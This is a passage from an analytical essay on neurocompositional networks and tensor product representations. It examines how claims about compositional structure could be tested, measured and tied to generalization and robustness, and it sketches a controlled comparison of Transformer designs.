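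The design claim is that networks with more explicit structure generalize better from the same data and computing power. The founders' copying experiment fits this prediction. If ordinary networks of the same size, tuned with equal care, learned the same tasks from equally few examples, that would be evidence against the claim. Advocates of scale expect any advantage to disappear once training is varied enough or includes practice at combining. Marcus would expect explicit roles to fall short of an exact rule, leaving some errors on new combinations.

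The descriptive claim is that networks learn TPRs through ordinary training. If so, a single formula that uses the same filler vector in every role should reproduce a network's internal vectors, even for filler-role pairs left out when researchers fitted the formula. A network would be a clear counterexample if it handled order perfectly but its encoding of "C in third place" couldn't be predicted from its encodings of C in other places and other letters in third place. Rival views depend less on the result. Someone who thinks training is enough can accept that training produces TPRs. Marcus, who doubts that ordinary networks have proper variables, would presumably expect the formula to fail for unfamiliar pairs.

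Proponents claim that this structure makes networks more robust and easier to control. If so, correcting a network with explicit roles should take fewer edits and cause fewer side effects than correcting an ordinary network. If edits to ordinary networks work just as well, explicit roles add little control. The 2022 article's own demonstration of editing suggests that they might, because it used an ordinary recurrent network. Five successive word replacements in the network's internal vector changed its output from 13 robot commands to the 30 that the altered instruction required. Advocates of scale would be satisfied with such tools for ordinary networks, while Marcus would want control through rules that people can read.

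### Does the program win either way?

A critic could object that the founders can claim success whatever researchers find. If ordinary networks lack TPRs, the founders can say this is why those networks generalize badly and need TPRs built in. If researchers do find TPRs in ordinary networks, the founders can say they were right about how networks represent structure.

These two answers rely on different claims. The more completely ordinary training produces TPRs, the less a designer gains by building them in, so finding TPRs in ordinary networks should raise confidence in the descriptive claim and lower confidence in the design claim. The program would be unfalsifiable if its defenders counted the finding in favour of both.

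McCoy and colleagues suggest that learning from human amounts of data might still require a predisposition toward symbols. Researchers can test this by training networks on much less text. If the suggestion is right, those networks' encodings should fit a tensor product representation (TPR) less well, and built-in roles should help most at that scale.

The objection has little force against the design and practical claims, because these compare a network that has explicit roles with another network, and the first could perform worse. It has more force against the historical claim, because the founders identified the compositional structure in convolutional networks and Transformers after both had succeeded. If a very different design succeeded next, they might find some compositional structure in that too. They could avoid this by stating beforehand which designs count as structured, and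 to what degree.

There is a good case that the descriptive claim can be tested, because particular role schemes sometimes fail to fit. In the language models that encoded lists of nouns, for instance, roles based on the preceding word fit much worse than bidirectional roles, even though there were 301 of them and only 12 bidirectional ones.

McCoy and colleagues also checked that their method can give a negative result. They built networks with two kinds of encoder, both using random vectors that stayed fixed during training. One encoder computed TPRs. The other assigned an unrelated vector to each pair of letter and position, then added the vectors for the pairs in a sequence. Decoders trained on either encoding copied sequences with over 99% accuracy. The researchers' formula worked for both encoders when they fitted it in the usual way. When they left out some pairs during fitting, it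 still worked for the TPR encoder but failed completely for the other.

The general hypothesis is harder to disprove. A bad fit rules out only one role scheme, and researchers can then try another, since McCoy and colleagues count the hypothesis as supported if any TPR fits closely. Their formula also covers the main alternatives to TPRs. They take a close but imperfect fit as support for limitivism, but don't specify the limit at which networks would have exact symbols.

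The fitting procedure also allows some freedom. The researchers added a penalty for using many numbers to keep the formula from storing every pair separately. When they applied the formula to the full-stop vectors of three language models, its accuracy on examples with five withheld pairs was 0% without the penalty and 86–90% with it. They had a principled reason for the penalty, and in most experiments they chose its strength using one set of withheld pairs and ran the final test on another. Still, someone who had stopped at the result without the penalty would have reported a refutation. For arithmetic in GPT-OSS, the penalty raised accuracy on two withheld pairs from 8% to 43%, still below the 50% achievable by elimination.

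Researchers could make the hypothesis much easier to refute by fixing a short list of role schemes in advance, along with the penalty and the margin by which the formula must beat guessing. They could also specify the limit, such as increasing amounts of training. If networks approach exact symbols as they train, the fit should improve from one saved copy of a model to the next. If it stayed the same or got worse while the model's performance improved, this version of limitivism would be wrong. Pythia, one of the seven language models, would be a natural place to start because it belongs to a suite designed for studying models across training and size.

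### Measuring structure apart from success

Testing whether more structure causes better generalization requires a measure of structure that doesn't depend on generalization. Smolensky and colleagues speak of a network's degree of neurocompositionality, and they rank the networks in their copying task by architecture, with the LSTM lowest, the ordinary Transformer in the middle and the NECSTransformer highest. The ranking doesn't depend on generalization scores, so it isn't circular. But it doesn't show how much the networks differ in structure, and a network may not use the structure its designers provided.

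Training can also produce structure that a network's design lacks. In the experiments on letter sequences, McCoy and colleagues fitted their formula to plain feedforward networks, which have neither a running memory nor attention. On examples with two withheld pairs, the formula scored 100% for these networks on all three tasks, compared with 88–100% for recurrent networks and 92–99% for Transformers that had to encode each sequence in one vector. The researchers also used these examples to set the penalty, so the figures may overstate how well the formula fits. Even so, the networks with the least built-in structure had encodings at least as systematic as the others.

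Duneau (2025), in *Towards a Comparative Framework for Compositional AI Models*, gives terms for this difference. A model is syntactically compositional if it can be broken down into parts that match the parts of its input, and semantically compositional if it behaves as though it could be broken down this way. Both properties depend on the chosen set of rules. Compositional generalization then means that if a model is right on the training examples, it is also right on everything that can be built from the same parts by the same rules. For the copying task, this means being right on all 100,000 sequences after training on the permitted ones.

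That definition describes success, so what produces success needs a separate measure. Duneau's experiments illustrate this by comparing quantum circuits with neural networks, both assembled from word-sized components according to a text's grammar. The two scored within 5% of each other on longer texts and on substituted words, but differed by at least 10% on new combinations of familiar parts. Since both followed the same grammatical plan, the amount of compositional structure in the design can't explain that difference.

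*A Complexity-Based Theory of Compositionality* (2024) defines a measure on the vectors themselves:

$$C(Z) = \frac{K(Z)}{K(Z \mid W)}$$

Z is a collection of vectors, and K(Z) is the length of the shortest program that produces it. That program may first generate a symbolic description of each vector, and W stands for these descriptions. K(Z | W) is the length of the rest of the program, which consists of a rule for turning descriptions into vectors and corrections for the rule's errors. The score is high when a short rule turns varied descriptions into the right vectors.

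For example, suppose that 1,000 random five-digit sequences are each encoded as a vector of 64 numbers, and that each number in a rule takes 8 bits to store. Writing down the sequences takes about 16,610 bits. A TPR with eight numbers per filler and eight per role needs 10 × 8 + 5 × 8 = 120 numbers, or 960 bits (ignoring the few instructions for multiplying and adding). An encoding with a separate vector for each of the 50 pairs of digit and position needs 50 × 64 = 3,200 numbers, or 25,600 bits. If every sequence has its own unrelated vector, knowing the sequences doesn't shorten the program, and the shortest program just lists the vectors.

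| Encoding | Bits for the rule | Bits in total | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPR | 960 | 17,570 | 18.3 |
| A vector for each pair | 25,600 | 42,210 | 1.6 |
| A vector for each sequence | 512,000 | 512,000 | 1.0 |

A decoder could learn to copy these 1,000 sequences from any of the three encodings, so the score does not measure whether the decoder copies them successfully. Like the test with withheld pairs, the score also distinguishes a tensor product representation from a sum of unrelated pairs.

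But the measure fits the founders' theory poorly once the vectors deviate from the formula. If correcting each vector takes 100 bits, the corrections add 100,000 bits to both the top and the bottom of the ratio, and the TPR's score falls from 18.3 to about 1.16. The encoding with a vector for each pair falls to 1.13, so the two become almost indistinguishable. Every deviation counts as a lack of compositionality, whereas the founders suspect that deviations may be useful. The score also depends on the number of examples. With 10,000 sequences and no deviations, the same TPR would score about 174, so scores are comparable only between networks given the same inputs.

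Nobody can compute the score exactly for real networks, because that would require searching an exponentially large number of programs. *A Complexity-Based Theory of Compositionality* outlines a way to estimate it but leaves the precise implementation for future work.

*Attention as Binding* (Dhayalkar, 2026) proposes measures that would be easier to apply. They assess how closely a Transformer works like a vector symbolic architecture, the family of binding schemes that McCoy and colleagues treat as special cases of TPRs. One could insert known role and filler vectors into a model and check how well a probe recovers the filler when given the role. Repeating this with more bindings, or more similar ones, would show how quickly the bindings interfere with each other. One could also fit a simple binding operation to what an attention head does and see how closely it matches.

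Dhayalkar predicts that models with more of this structure will reason more consistently and generalize better, but reports no measurements. A correlation alone wouldn't confirm the prediction, since better training might improve both the structure and the performance. His suggestion of training penalties that keep roles and fillers separate is more promising, because researchers could use them to change how much structure a network has without changing its design, and then see whether generalization changes too.

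Momennejad and Raileanu (2026), in *A Compositional Framework for Open-ended Intelligence*, instead start from what a system could produce. Given a set P of basic operations and a set C of ways to combine them, they define the closure as everything one can build from these. If P contains "keep the vowels" and "reverse", and C allows chaining, the closure contains every chain of the two. The closure describes a system's potential range well. But two networks with the same operations and ways of combining them have the same closure even if one often combines the operations wrongly, and the design claim is about that difference in reliability.

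### What kind of robustness?

Smolensky and colleagues say that deeper forms of neurocompositional computing make AI systems more robust. Their tests of robustness all involve new combinations, such as digits in unfamiliar positions or characters in unfamiliar kinds of story. A network that passes these tests may still be easily disrupted by noise, inputs designed to fool it, or a change in its task.

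Robustness to noise can conflict with generalization across positions. When two roles are similar, a network carries more of what it learns about a word from one position to the other, but similar roles can also amplify noise. Suppose the role vectors are L = (1, 0) and R = (1, 0.1). The unbinding vector for L is then (1, −10). If noise adds 0.1 to the top right entry of the grid, the first number of the recovered filler falls by 1, so the network would recover lock = (1, 2) as (0, 2). With R = (0, 1) instead, the unbinding vector for L is (1, 0), and the same noise has no effect on the recovered filler.

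McCoy and colleagues suggest that a symbol system in a neural network might cope with some kinds of noise better than an ordinary symbolic program, because damage would weaken its output gradually. This is plausible, but they didn't test it.

Adversarial inputs are harder to handle than random noise because someone chooses them to cause errors. Explicit roles give no obvious protection against them. If a slightly altered input leads a network to select the wrong filler, even a perfectly regular encoding will pass it on as reliably as the right one. None of the founders' experiments tested this.

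They also did not test changed goals, such as having a network trained to copy sequences reverse them instead. An encoding that records every filler and its role would suit both tasks, so a new decoder might learn to reverse from few examples. But networks keep mainly what their training requires. A formula that ignores letter order could reproduce the encodings of the letter networks that learned to alphabetize, and such encodings would be useless for reversing. One could test robustness to changed goals by freezing the encoders of ordinary and explicit-role networks and counting how many examples a new decoder needs for each.

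### A decisive experiment

The design claim is the most important for anyone building AI, and a controlled experiment could come close to settling it. The experiment would go roughly as follows:

1. Networks translate nested commands in an invented language into actions. Some words have near-synonyms that occur in similar contexts, so the networks have to generalize from "lock" to "fasten" as well as to new structures.
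2. The researchers withhold 10%, 50% or 80% of the pairs of word and position from training. Test commands contain several withheld pairs at once, and no training command has the same meaning as a test command.
3. The main comparison is between two Transformers that both have relative positions and shared layers, one with explicit roles and one without. A control network has the extra multiplication but no roles, because it multiplies each filler by a vector computed from the filler itself. An ordinary Transformer trained by meta-learning and a hybrid with a rule engine represent the rival positions.
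4. All the networks have the same number of weights and use the same amount of computing in training, including the practice episodes of meta-learning. The network with explicit roles therefore has to be smaller elsewhere.
5. Each design gets the same number of attempts at finding good settings. The researchers choose the settings using one set of withheld pairs and run the final test on another.
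6. They repeat everything at several sizes, say from one million to one billion weights, and with training sets from a thousand to ten million commands.

Each combination also needs many runs from different random starting weights. Suppose one design learns the task perfectly in one third of runs and another in two thirds, roughly as the ordinary and explicit-role Transformers did with copying. With five runs of each, the standard error of the difference is about 0.30, nearly as large as the difference. With 100 runs of each, it is about 0.07. That many runs would be feasible only for the smaller networks, so the comparison would have to be rougher at the largest sizes.

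The positions would presumably expect different results:

| Position | Few training commands | Many varied commands and larger networks |
|---|---|---|
| Neurocompositional program | Explicit roles clearly ahead of the matched Transformer and the control | A smaller lead, largest when most pairs are missing |
| Training and scale | Little or no lead over meta-learning | No lead |
| Hybrid systems | The rule engine ahead, if it has the right rules | Networks still make errors, especially on deeply nested commands |

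If the network with explicit roles did no better than the matched Transformer at any size or amount of data, the design claim would be false for this kind of task. If it beat the matched Transformer but not the control, the extra multiplication would explain the gain. If it won only when training commands were few, that would support the founders' view that structure makes learning efficient, but companies with plentiful data would have little reason to change their designs. The hybrid's result would be harder to interpret because the invented language follows exact rules, which gives a rule engine an advantage it might lose in ordinary conversation.

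The researchers should also withhold some pairs when fitting a TPR to each network's vectors, and measure how good the fit is. If explicit roles improved generalization but not this fit, the founders' explanation of why the roles help would be in doubt.

The founders could run a smaller version of this last test without a new design by comparing the ordinary Transformers that learned to copy every sequence with those that didn't. If shared fillers make the difference, a TPR should fit the successful networks better on pairs withheld from the fitting, even if all the sequences are familiar. If it fits both groups equally well, the cause probably lies in how the networks use their encodings.
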